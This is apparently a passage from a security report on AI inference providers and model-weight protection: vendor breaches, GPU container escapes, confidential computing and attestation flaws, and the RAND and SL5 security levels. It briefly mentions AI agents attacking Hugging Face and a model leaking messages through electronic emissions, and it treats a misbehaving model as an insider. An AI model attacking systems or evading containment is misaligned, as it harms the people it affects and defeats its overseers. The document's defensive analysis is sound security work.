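| Notion's transcripts at Fireworks | Notion and Fireworks | Fireworks | Notion, by deleting them after use |
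| Cursor's shared storage | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor, by removing old sessions and the credentials in them |
| Cursor's publishing credential | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor, by requiring a second approval or checking who signed the extension |

Fireworks could not have secured the cloud company's systems, but it decided what its own development machines could reach. Engineers use such machines for experiments and usually guard them less closely than the systems that serve customers, so real customer data should not be stored on them or reachable from them. Fireworks warned Notion about real records four days after it suspected a loss of synthetic data, which suggests that it did not have a reliable list of the data those machines held or could reach.

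According to Cybernews, Fireworks removed elevated privileges that accounts did not need and made it harder to create unauthorised credentials. These repairs suggest that some accounts had too much access and that the controls on creating credentials were too weak. One stolen login should not have given access to many customers' accounts. An inference provider's staff need some access to fix a customer's failed job, but the provider can grant it for one account at a time and let it expire after an hour or so.

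Customers had very little chance of detecting the theft themselves. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access to its area at Fireworks, but they did not go off because the intruders were using Fireworks' own credentials and looked like staff to its systems. Only the provider can close this gap. It could send customers a record of each time its employees open their data, so that customers can question any access they didn't expect.

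Cursor, by contrast, owned the storage area and could have logged who read it. A monitoring system can recognise when someone copies a large volume of year-old records, perhaps from an unfamiliar address.

Each company in the chain could warn only its own customers. The cloud company dealt with Fireworks and had no reason to know about Notion. Fireworks knew Notion but not the firms that use it, and Notion knew those firms better than it knew the people whose names their staff had typed into a chat. So the warning had to pass through every company in turn, and each took time to investigate before passing it on.

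As a precaution, Notion had left names and workspace numbers out of most of the transcripts. This would make it hard for a thief to connect them with a person or company, but it also made it hard for Notion to work out whom to warn. Leaving identifiers out is still the better choice, since it protects people even when nobody notices the theft. A customer that also wants to be able to warn those affected could label each record with a random number and keep the list that links numbers to accounts on its own systems.

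### What the customers could have done

Uber, Notion and Cursor could each say truthfully that their vendor was breached. Uber has the strongest case that it was not also at fault. It had set up alerts, which were defeated with Fireworks' own credentials, and it disconnected on the day it learned of the intrusion. But the licence numbers may not have needed to be at Fireworks. A model that sorts messages from drivers, for example, works just as well if Uber first replaces each licence number with a placeholder. A model that checks photographs of licences needs the numbers only until the check is finished.

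Notion's position is weaker on data retention. It deleted its files from Fireworks on the morning of 3 November, so it was able to delete them. Notion had little reason to leave a transcript with a supplier once the Insights classifier had processed it. Daily deletion would have left perhaps a day's worth of transcripts for thieves to find, if Fireworks kept no other copies on its development machines. A customer cannot check that from outside, so it has to put a deletion rule in the contract and ask for evidence that the provider follows it.

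Cursor's explanation starts with Fireworks, but most of the harm to Cursor's users came from Cursor's own weaknesses. Cursor sensibly gave Fireworks a read-only key, which prevented the attackers from changing the records. But a key's scope also includes how much it can read, and this one gave access to a store of old sessions that Cursor had never fully cleared of credentials. Those credentials should have stopped working long before. A single credential was also enough to put a new extension on thousands of computers, with no check that Anthropic had made it. After researchers showed that any extension installed in Cursor could read the keys stored there, Cursor had replied in April that users were responsible for deciding what to trust, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Extension Flaw Exposes Developer API Keys* (2026).

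Companies that lose data through a supplier sometimes accept a share of the blame. In August 2025, thieves took customer-support records from the internet company Cloudflare by breaking into the maker of a chatbot on its website. Cloudflare (2025) wrote, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use." It had searched the stolen text for its own access tokens and replaced all 104 that it found, and it published its account ten days after learning of the theft. A company can do such a search quickly only if it still knows exactly what its supplier had. After a breach at the analytics firm Mixpanel the same year, OpenAI dropped Mixpanel, reviewed its other suppliers and raised its security requirements for all of them.

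Leaving a supplier protects a customer only if the customer also withdraws the supplier's access. Attackers who took over accounts at Qubole, a data-processing service, entered dozens of companies' Amazon cloud accounts between 14 and 26 October 2026. Some of those companies no longer used the access they had given Qubole but had never withdrawn it, according to Playtech's *Hackerii au furat date de la zeci de companii prin conturi AWS* (2026). Deleting files or ending a contract doesn't cancel a key, so a departing customer has to cancel every key it issued to the supplier and replace every secret it stored there.

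It is harder to say when a customer should disconnect. Uber did so on 9 October and Notion on 3 November. Between those dates, Notion could have read that Fireworks had suffered a breach, but also that the breach involved few accounts and no customer data. Given what Fireworks had published, it was reasonable to stay, especially since disconnecting meant that Notion had to suspend Insights and stop offering open-weight models through Fireworks. Even so, any customer could have replaced its keys and deleted old files in early October without interrupting its service. Open-weight models also make it easier to leave because other companies can serve the same model, so a customer that has already tested a second provider can disconnect even if the warning is uncertain.

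## NEAR AI and the isolation of customers on shared accelerators

The attackers who reached Uber's data at Fireworks used the provider's own credentials. On a shared machine, an attack can also come from another customer's program. NEAR AI, which like Fireworks runs open-weight models for customers, offers protection against both kinds of attack by processing requests in encrypted memory that neither its staff nor other customers should be able to read. In November 2026, an intruder gained access that made it possible to read those requests.

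### How customers share a machine

Containers are the cheapest way to divide a machine, but they all share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes one such flaw, Copy Fail, which attackers were exploiting in spring 2026. It affected every major Linux distribution since 2017, could be exploited reliably every time, and let attackers escape from any container in a Kubernetes cluster.

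Such flaws are also getting cheaper to find. In October 2026 OpenAI used an unreleased model to search the Linux kernel for them. The search produced 948 working ways to turn limited access into full control of a standard desktop system, at about $1,279 each, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Some probably fail inside a container, where an operator can block many of the kernel functions that programs normally use. OpenAI is reporting the flaws to the kernel's developers, but installing a kernel fix usually means restarting the machine.

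Each virtual machine has its own kernel and runs on a hypervisor, the program that divides up the physical machine. A customer who takes over one virtual machine's kernel still needs a flaw in the hypervisor to reach another virtual machine. Hypervisors have flaws too, but a customer's program has much less to attack in a hypervisor than in a kernel.

The GPU also has to keep each customer's data separate. In January 2024 the security firm Trail of Bits showed that an attacker could read other programs' data from the memory of some Apple, AMD and Qualcomm GPUs. The leaks ranged from 5 to 180 megabytes, according to OODA Loop's *A Flaw in Millions of Apple, AMD, and Qualcomm GPUs* (2024). Chip designers had spent years preventing such leaks in CPUs, but had built GPUs mainly for speed.

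A customer who can afford it may rent a dedicated host, a machine that nobody else uses at the same time. The operator still has to wipe the machine between customers and protect the keys that give access to it. Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity from 4 to 20 October 2026 on Brev, NVIDIA's cloud platform for developers. The intruders may have obtained keys to customers' virtual machines. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no misuse, but a dedicated host would not have stopped someone who had a key.

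Some operators move their own functions off the customer's machine. CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out GPUs, runs its networking, storage and security functions on a separate network processor, NVIDIA's BlueField-3. A customer who takes full control of the host therefore doesn't control the network rules around it. CoreWeave writes that "a misconfiguration cannot weaken" this boundary, which seems too strong, since its staff still write the rules and the processor's software can have flaws. The arrangement separates the customer from the operator rather than from other customers, so two customers on one host would still need virtual machines between them.

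### The NVIDIA Container Toolkit

A container normally needs extra software to use a GPU. On NVIDIA hardware this is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which connects each new container to the machine's GPUs and drivers. Part of the toolkit runs outside the container with full administrator rights, so a flaw there can let code escape the container even if the kernel is secure.

Wiz's researchers came across the toolkit while investigating whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's models and prompts. They found so many possible ways to attack it that they studied it instead of the GPU. On 1 September 2024 they reported a vulnerability in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132, to NVIDIA. An attacker who got a machine to run a prepared container image could read all its files and then take control of it. The Hacker News (2025) gives the vulnerability's severity as 9.0 out of 10.

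According to Wiz, the flaw was present in more than 35% of cloud environments. That figure measures how common the toolkit is, not how many of those environments ran different customers' containers on the same machine. A company that ran only container images it had built itself was at much less risk than a service that let customers bring their own. A customer who broke out of their container on such a service could have used secrets found on the machine to attack the provider's control systems and, through them, all the other customers.

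NVIDIA released a corrected version, 1.16.2, on 26 September. Amazon followed with new machine images for its Kubernetes service, as Wiz (2024) noted in an updated advisory. The fix was incomplete, and Trend Micro warned in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* that systems with the September update might still allow an escape. An operator who had installed it promptly could therefore have been exposed for months without knowing.

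Wiz demonstrated another escape, CVE-2025-23266, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025. A start-up step that ran with administrator rights on the host accepted settings from the container image, which a customer may have written. The severity score was again 9.0. NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July and fixed the flaw in version 1.17.8 of the toolkit. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025) recorded no known exploitation as of 18 July.

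Published version lists conflict on the GPU Operator, the program that installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, and could have confused operators who relied on them. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* lists version 25.3.1 as affected, but TechRepublic's *Critical Flaw in NVIDIA AI Toolkit Puts Cloud Services at Risk* lists it as the fix. TechRepublic is probably right, because Wiz's own workaround instructions are for users of earlier versions.

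In July 2026 NVIDIA disclosed another flaw, CVE-2026-24260, in toolkit versions up to 1.19.0. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives its severity as 8.5. Like the 2024 flaw, it is a race condition, in which an attacker changes something after the toolkit checks it but before the toolkit uses it.

Three serious flaws in under two years support Wiz's advice to put a stronger barrier than a container, such as a virtual machine, between customers. Operators also can't set priorities by which machines face the internet, because these attacks arrive inside a container image. A machine on a private network is exposed if an engineer runs an image from an untrusted source.

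### How confidential computing works

An ordinary virtual machine keeps neighbours out, but the operator can read its memory through the hypervisor. Confidential computing is meant to close that route, and a customer can check that it is in use:

1. The chip maker builds a secret key into each processor and issues a certificate for it. This key is the hardware root of trust. The customer relies on it because only a genuine chip should be able to sign with it.
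2. The processor starts a protected virtual machine, a form of trusted execution environment (TEE), and encrypts its memory with a key that stays inside the chip. The operator can stop this machine but sees only scrambled data. AI work also needs a GPU with a confidential mode and an encrypted connection between the GPU and the processor.
3. As the protected machine starts, the hardware and its firmware compute hashes of the software it loads. These hashes are called the measurement.
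4. The customer's program sends a random number. The chip signs a statement that includes this number, the measurement and the version of its security patches. This is the attestation.
5. The customer's program checks the signature and compares the measurement with the published hash of the software it expects. Only if they match does it release a key or send a request, encrypted so that only the protected machine can read it.

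A model developer can use the same procedure to run its weights on rented machines. It stores the weights encrypted and gives the decryption key only to a machine that passes the check.

Every step needs care. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 issues, eight of them severe, in the system WhatsApp uses to summarise messages with AI. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, designed the system so that even Meta could not read the messages. But the system loaded some configuration files after taking the measurement, so a malicious employee could have added code that recorded every message while the attestation still looked correct.

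Another mistake was to trust the patch version that the firmware reported, because compromised firmware can report a false one. Meta now checks the version against a certificate signed by AMD, which the firmware cannot forge.

The original design also left out the random number in step 4. An attacker who broke into one protected machine could have saved its attestation and encryption keys, then presented them to WhatsApp users from a fake server indefinitely. With a fresh number in each attestation, an old attestation no longer passes. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 issues completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the problems to this particular implementation and thinks the approach can work, though it expects other companies to make the same errors.

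Large models are slow to measure. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, write that hashing a 100-gigabyte model on a CPU can take several minutes. Someone could also alter the model after the check, while it moves to the GPU. They propose computing the hash on the GPU, where the model runs. Their design cannot yet prove in hardware that the check took place. That proof depends on Intel's TDX Connect, which extends the protected area from the CPU to the accelerator.

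The protection covers some attackers much better than others:

| Attacker | Does confidential computing keep them out? |
|---|---|
| Another customer on the same machine | Yes, from reading memory directly |
| A member of the operator's staff, or a thief with their password | Yes, from reading memory; they can still switch the machine off |
| An intruder who controls the hypervisor | Yes, if the measurement covers everything the protected machine loads |
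| An outsider who exploits a flaw in the protected software | No |
| Whoever controls a service that handles the data before or after | No, unless the data is encrypted all the way through that service |
| A program that observes timing or power use | Not reliably |
| Someone with physical access and the right equipment | Not reliably |
| The chip maker | No, the customer has to trust it |

Using GATEBLEED, an attack developed at North Carolina State University, researchers could determine whether a particular item was in a model's training data by running a program with no special permissions. Chips save energy by switching off parts they aren't using, and the pattern of switching differs slightly when a model processes data it was trained on. The researchers tested the attack on Intel's AMX, an accelerator built into some of its server processors. They warned that a hardware fix could take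 years, according to ITPro's *Researchers sound alarm over AI hardware vulnerabilities that expose training data*. The attack reveals much less than a copy of the weights or prompts would, but even knowing that an item was in the training data can be sensitive, for example if the data consists of medical records.

### The NEAR AI breach

On 8 November 2026, an intruder was running code on one of NEAR AI's inference servers after exploiting a flaw in SGLang, the inference server software. According to NEAR AI (2026), the intruder could have read the requests the server was processing that day, including those sent in confidential mode. The memory encryption had not failed. The model can only process decrypted requests, so the server has to decrypt each one inside the protected machine, where both SGLang and the intruder's code were running.

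No one could have relied on attestation for a warning either. It can confirm that a server started with the expected copy of SGLang, but that copy contained the flaw. The hardware generally measures software as it loads, so code that an intruder injects later usually leaves the measurement unchanged. A customer who checked the server on 8 November could well have received a valid attestation.

NEAR AI has not established that the intruder read any requests, but it has confirmed thefts from other parts of its network. The intruder moved from the inference server to an internal system behind Private Chat, a product the company had already withdrawn, and downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, with plan and balance details for some. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents that NEAR AI was running on an older system without confidential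 computing. Logs exposed two customers' access keys, which the company cancelled.

The protected machine therefore gave access to everything else. Confidential computing stops the operator's other systems from reading a protected machine's memory, but it does not stop a program inside the machine from connecting to those systems. An operator has to restrict those connections with ordinary network rules and narrow credentials, and should probably be stricter than usual because it cannot inspect the memory of a protected machine that it suspects.

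NEAR AI attributes the breach to a vulnerability in SGLang, but Andrew Miller puts more of the blame on the company in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026). He explains that SGLang has a function for updating a model's weights that can also run code. An administrator password is supposed to protect this function, but NEAR AI's published configurations never set one. The company relied instead on its own proxy to filter incoming requests, and a bug in the proxy let the attacker's request through.

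On this account SGLang's developers, like Ray's, left the operator to protect a powerful function. But NEAR AI had more warning than most Ray users. A company called teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had been reviewing the software NEAR AI publishes. In August it noted that SGLang's control functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy kept outsiders from reaching them. It missed both the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy. Setting the password in August would probably have stopped the attack.

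Publishing the configuration let teemoon find the missing password, and it would have let an attacker find it too. That risk is acceptable for a service whose customers are supposed to verify it, but only if someone at the company acts on outsiders' reports. Miller writes that a single professional audit, by zkSecurity in 2025, has covered part of the software that NEAR AI and similar providers use. He knows of no provider in this business that pays outsiders to report flaws in the software.

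### What NEAR AI's users and other SGLang operators still don't know

NEAR AI published its report on 9 November, a day after the intruder could have read requests. In it, the company says it has completed a full forensic review but also describes its findings as those of an investigation "to date". Miller dates the attack to between 6 and 8 November, but NEAR AI mentions only 8 November as a day when requests were exposed. The company has not explained why earlier requests would have been safe if the intruder was already on the server.

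NEAR AI contacted the owners of the 18 agents and the users whose account details the intruder had downloaded, and told everyone else they did not need to do anything. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) points out that the company has not said whether it contacted people whose requests passed through the server that day. These customers had the most reason to expect secrecy, and some may have typed passwords or keys that they should now replace.

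Some people who use NEAR AI's servers may never have heard of the company. The browser maker Brave, for example, uses NEAR AI's protected servers for chats between its Leo assistant and a model called GLM 5.3 Flash. NEAR AI has not said whether the affected server handled any of those chats. It is reasonable to ask, because the configuration that Miller cites as lacking a password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, but the missing password doesn't show which server the intruder entered.

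Other organisations that run SGLang have also had little information about the flaw. According to The Hacker News, NEAR AI told the SGLang project about it and fixed its own servers, but gave no CVE number or list of affected versions. Without either, a company's scanner cannot find the flaw. An operator can still act on Miller's account by setting the administrator password and blocking the control functions from any network that carries customers' requests. Operators already had reason to watch SGLang, because The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) had covered other flaws in it in March.

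### The same problem in vLLM

CVE-2026-22778, a flaw in the rival inference server vLLM, would have been harder to block in this way. According to *Last Week in AI Security* (2026), an attacker could take over a vLLM server by sending it a link to a malicious video. One of vLLM's error messages leaked information about the server's memory, which made it easier to exploit a flaw in a video decoder that came with another package. The vulnerability, rated 9.8 for severity, affected servers that accepted video and ran vLLM versions 0.8.3 to 0.14.0. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

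The attacker at NEAR AI needed access to a control function that no customer should be able to reach. But a vLLM server that offers video has to open files from strangers, so an attack would look like a normal request to a proxy in front of it. Requiring a key gave only partial protection, because one route into vLLM processed requests before checking the key. Operators who could not update could only turn video off or restrict who could connect.

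Operators can set vLLM not to run code supplied with a model, but in a separate flaw, CVE-2026-27893, two of vLLM's own files did not apply that setting. An operator who followed the advice about untrusted model files could therefore still have run the code inside them. Version 0.18.0 fixed the flaw.

Running vLLM in a protected machine would not have prevented either attack, but putting less software in that machine would have helped. A provider can decode each video in a separate virtual machine, as a hub can when it processes uploaded datasets, and pass only the decoded images to the model.

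### Protection that nobody had switched on

Phala, another provider of confidential inference, had a simpler problem. Miller reports that the breached server was running in a bypass mode meant for developers, so its hardware protection was ineffective. The attackers also needed to get past Phala's outer defences, and did so through a monitoring dashboard that no TEE protected. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had previously reported similar problems with Phala's live traffic.

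An experiment by the security firm Dragos revealed the breach. From July to November 2026, its researchers sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and keys, then waited for somebody to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that attackers had obtained data from at least three providers and tested some of the stolen keys within hours. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes customers' requests to many inference companies, then disconnected three providers, apparently including Phala. Phala had been receiving most of its traffic through OpenRouter, 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, but received none from it after 11 November.

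Miller notes that confidential providers handle at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's traffic, so one in a group of three is more than their share. The group is too small to show that they are less secure than others, but it does show that a provider's selling confidential computing is little evidence that a given request received it. A customer's program therefore has to check the attestation each time and send nothing if the check fails.

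Part of the route can also be unprotected even when the attestation is valid. Venice, which resells confidential inference from NEAR AI and Phala, passes on its users' encrypted prompts. The provider encrypts the answer with a key from the user's request, but that key is outside the encrypted prompt, in a part of the request that Venice's server always rewrites. Somebody who controlled the server could substitute their own key and read the answers. A researcher known as KTibow reported the weakness in November 2026. Four volunteer reviews since March, including one by Miller, had missed it, which is a reason to be cautious about his view that public code and attestations let outsiders catch such problems.

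The systems that manage protected machines need as much attention as the machines themselves. On 1 June 2026 an attacker used a bug in Phala's cloud service to change other customers' protected machines. According to Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026), the company reversed every unauthorised change and emailed the affected customers. A client that compares attestation measurements should be able to detect changed software, but attestation doesn't restore the original.

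### Physical attacks and disturbed memory

In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack on the memory of protected machines. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted data passing through. The processors they tested always encrypted the same data at the same address identically, so the researchers could use repeated patterns to work out secret keys inside Intel and AMD processors, including keys that sign attestations.

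A stolen signing key is worse than a single leaked request because its holder can produce a convincing attestation for a machine that has no protection and could be anywhere. NVIDIA's confidential GPUs were affected too, because customers rely on the processor's attestation to know that the GPU is connected to a protected machine.

Intel and AMD replied that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat model, the list of attackers a product is designed to resist. U.Today's *Shiba Inu Developer Breaks Silence on X With Decentralization Perspective* (2025) reports a similar dispute earlier that month over another attack, which also cost about $1,000 and targeted computers that process blockchain transactions. Rand Hindi, whose company Zama sells a competing way to compute on encrypted data, said the only fix was to keep untrusted people away from the hardware.

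The chip makers' position is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose guards and locked racks make it hard to attach a device to a server unnoticed. It fits less well with how providers describe the product. NEAR AI writes that confidential computing "protects data from the operator and the host", but the operator can open the machine. It would be more accurate to promise customers protection from an operator's software and remote staff, as long as the operator does not tamper with the hardware.

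Customers can reduce the risk by finding out where a chip is. According to Trail of Bits, Meta added controls on which processors WhatsApp's system would trust because AMD's protection does not fully cover advanced physical attacks. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes work on proving that a known cloud company hosts a protected machine. It reports that Google Cloud's attestations for Intel and AMD machines carried no real endorsement from Google as the operator. A scheme called Proof of Cloud relies on witnesses instead. An attack would still be possible with proof of location, but the attacker would need access to a guarded building rather than to any machine with the right chip.

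Another experiment, GPUHammer, needed no physical access. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar of the University of Toronto published it in July 2025. It adapts Rowhammer, an attack on ordinary computer memory in which a program reads certain rows so often that bits in neighbouring rows change. GPUHammer caused eight such changes on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with GDDR6 memory. Changing a single bit in the right place cut an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%.

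This is a failure of integrity, because the attacker can ruin the model's answers but learns nothing about the model. The file on disk still has the correct hash because only the copy in the GPU's memory has changed. The attacker must run a program on the same GPU as the victim, so a customer with a GPU to itself was not exposed to this attack. NVIDIA advised turning on error-correcting code, which detects and repairs single changed bits. On the A6000 it slowed AI work by up to 10% and used about 6% of the memory. An operator that rents one GPU to several customers should accept the slowdown and the loss of memory.

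### What chip makers and cloud operators owe their customers

Only NVIDIA, Intel and AMD can repair their firmware and hardware, and in practice only NVIDIA can repair its toolkit. Their duties include checking that a fix closes the whole flaw, which NVIDIA failed to do in September 2024, and listing affected versions clearly enough for an operator to act on. They also need to state in plain language which attackers their products don't resist, because customers of a confidential service seldom read a chip maker's threat model and the provider's marketing may leave out the exceptions.

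Cloud operators have to install those fixes, separate customers with something stronger than containers, and keep their own management systems and keys off machines that run customers' code. They can also disclose things that only they know, such as whether memory correction is on and whether a GPU is shared. CoreWeave's chief security officer suggests asking any provider whether hardware or only software separates its customers, and how soon it installs a fix after a flaw becomes public. These are good questions, though CoreWeave presumably chose ones it could answer well.

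Operators should also describe their barriers accurately. Amazon's AgentCore Code Interpreter runs code written by AI agents. Researchers at BeyondTrust found that its sandbox mode, which was supposed to have no network access, still allowed DNS queries, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. An attacker could use these queries to send data out. The Hacker News reported in March that Amazon described the DNS access as intended and told customers who need complete isolation to use a different mode. The design may be defensible, but a customer who chose "sandbox" for sensitive work had good reason to think the data could not get out.

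An inference provider that rents protected machines remains responsible for the software it runs inside them. NEAR AI now says it will examine its inference software and surrounding services as rigorously as the protected environment itself. Doing so will require frequent updates to SGLang, and each update changes the measurement, so customers' programs will need the new hash. Somebody has to review each new version before customers accept its hash. Otherwise, the check will confirm only that the server is running NEAR AI's latest release.

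## Protecting frontier model weights from states

The makers of confidential-computing chips don't promise that the chips will resist an attacker who can physically tamper with a server. A state can send such an attacker, and it can also bribe an employee, tap a cable, alter equipment on its way to a data centre, or save up software flaws that nobody else has found. The developer of a leading model has to decide which of these attacks it will try to defend against. Public discussion of that decision mostly uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024).

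### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

RAND studied only the theft of weights, not tampering or shutdowns. It chose weights because stealing them spares a thief the most expensive part of the work, which is training. It cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure of its calculations), but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets, because they fill terabytes and few employees need to read the files directly.

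The researchers interviewed 32 people, including 14 staff of leading AI companies and six government security specialists. They used these interviews and published attacks to compile 38 attack vectors, which are methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. Fifteen are conventional hacking, such as exploiting software flaws, taking over credentials, or bypassing the system that controls access. Five are specific to AI. One of these is distillation, in which the attacker trains a new model on the target model's answers. Three involve eavesdropping or reaching machines that have no network connection, and three go through suppliers, as the LiteLLM attackers did. Five depend on people, for example through bribery, extortion or a planted job candidate. The other seven are physical and range from a hidden device to a military takeover of the site.

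Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, according to how likely a single operation was to succeed against an average technology company. These scores understate the danger from a persistent attacker. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed.

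The scores are rough averages of opinion, and the experts agreed much less about states than about criminals. Many of the national security experts told RAND that most of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A list based on public cases therefore probably underestimates what states can do.

### Five kinds of attacker and five levels

RAND sorts attackers by their resources into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and defines a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. The experts' scores for an attack method determine the level at which a defence against it first appears. For example, if they give a method the lowest score, 1, for criminal gangs in OC3 but a 3 for state hackers in OC4, the defence first appears at SL4. Each level also includes the defences from the levels below it.

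| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack targets at random (OC1) | Commercial security tools, multi-step login, access logs, regular updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, compulsory outside reviews, staff on call at all times |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Centralised storage of weights, software that makes them hard to copy, an insider-threat programme, searches for hidden devices, two independent layers of defence |
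| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers (OC4) | Limits on output that hardware enforces, confidential computing, audited hardware, vetting of investors, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone on site, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight layers |

SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 addresses them partly by letting fewer people access the weights and partly by restricting how those people use them. A researcher might, for instance, run experiments on a model through a program that has no command for copying the weights. This restriction also hinders an outsider who has stolen the researcher's login.

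Going beyond SL3 is much more disruptive. Eight of the 38 attack methods are probably out of reach for the first three classes of attacker but feasible for states. At SL4 the developer therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at critical points, which may mean changing how it sets up its data centres. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 unattainable and said that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

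Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another. A company with excellent network defences can still lose its weights if it guards a second copy poorly. RAND also describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance scheme, so a claim that a laboratory has reached a certain security level is a judgement.

### The SL5 standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned RAND's top security level into draft requirements for defending against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. They lead the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project that began in March 2025. Its contributors include OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, though neither necessarily endorses the whole draft.

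Their main use case is a laboratory whose models do most of its AI research. Such a laboratory would earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so the model might not need an internet connection. That would remove OpenAI's 2024 objection that weights are useful only when they are online.

The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's catalogue of security controls. The catalogue leaves many details open, and an overlay fills them in for a particular purpose. For example, one NIST control requires two people to authorise certain actions but lets each organisation choose the actions. Thiergart and colleagues direct it mainly at operations on the protected models and their encryption keys, and require one of the two people on weight operations to be a specially vetted custodian. Version 0.1 adds to ten of the catalogue's families of controls:

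| Control family | What the draft adds |
|---|---|
| Access control | Two-person approval; a separate holding area for outside data until it passes screening |
| Configuration management | A ban on all software near the weights except tested, signed programs |
| Identification and authentication | Accelerators that prove their identity to each other |
| Physical and environmental protection | Escorts, interlocking doors, shielding against electronic emissions |
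| Program management | An insider-threat team that includes legal and personnel staff |
| Personnel security | Five sensitivity levels for jobs, with deeper vetting at the higher ones |
| System and services acquisition | Security features in chip contracts; shielded racks |
| Supply chain risk management | Alternative suppliers; inspection for tampering and counterfeits |
| System and communications protection | Isolated networks, a cap on outbound traffic, encrypted links between sites |
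| System and information integrity | Accelerators that run only authorised code |

The laboratory would do its research on a network with no outside connections. Smaller areas of that network, called weight enclaves, would hold the models and the machines that run them. AI models could write and test research code in confined parts of the wider network, but only tested and signed programs could enter an enclave. The draft bans interactive coding inside enclaves, so researchers couldn't change a line of code and immediately try it on a model there, as they are used to doing.

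Version 0.1 concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The aim is for laboratories to be able to switch to SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. Three kinds of preparation must begin before that decision.

Buildings come first because the protected rooms need continuous walls, floors and ceilings, shielding that stops radio signals from escaping, and no windows unless safety rules require them. The draft's requirements are based on those for the rooms where US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence. Adding such an enclosure to a working data centre would mean cutting through its power lines and cooling pipes, probably while thousands of accelerators stood idle.

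Adding security features to chips takes years because the maker has to include them before it sends the design to the factory, so a laboratory has to ask for them several years before the chips arrive. The draft calls for accelerators that can protect their own memory even when an intruder controls the rest of the computer. According to Thiergart and colleagues, NVIDIA's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area in the ordinary processor for this protection.

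Staff need vetting before they can start, and the most trusted group has to be fairly large. Only people at the highest of the five sensitivity levels may enter a protected room without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Keeping two people in a room around the clock takes 336 working hours a week, which requires nine people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for illness or holidays. Each would have interviews, fill in a background form modelled on the government's, and be checked again every 13 months.

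The draft also counts a misbehaving AI model as an insider but leaves specific measures against one to a later version. That gap looks more serious now that OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face. Many of the existing measures would help, because an isolated network is as effective at containing a model as at keeping out a spy. But the draft relies on screening to stop harmful data from reaching the models, and it acknowledges that no current screening method is good enough against a sophisticated attacker.

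### Buildings, power and physical attack

Physical security becomes stricter at each of RAND's security levels. SL2 requires guards and a visitor log, SL3 adds routine searches for intruders and unauthorised devices, and SL4 bans devices near the machines that store the weights. At SL5, someone supervises everyone who enters.

Thiergart and colleagues give more exact requirements. People must enter a protected room through a small chamber with two interlocking doors, which stops anyone from following an authorised person in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 minutes if staff have locked it in approved containers. Racks that hold the protected models need shielding that reduces electronic emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, because a receiver outside could pick up traces of what a computer is processing.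 A model might even learn to send messages by varying these emissions.

The draft treats power and cooling mainly as ways information could leak. A machine's power use varies with its work, so an attacker who measures the supply line may learn something about that work. The draft requires equipment that smooths the supply, and every pipe, duct and cable must pass through the wall without compromising the enclosure. RAND already includes air conditioners in the supply chain that a developer has to monitor at SL3.

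The building controls that run cooling, doors and fire protection deserve the same attention. They are computers too, and outside contractors often maintain them over a network. An intruder who turns off the cooling can force a cluster to shut down without accessing a model. A data-centre operator can reduce this risk by putting building controls on a separate network and opening remote access only while a contractor needs it.

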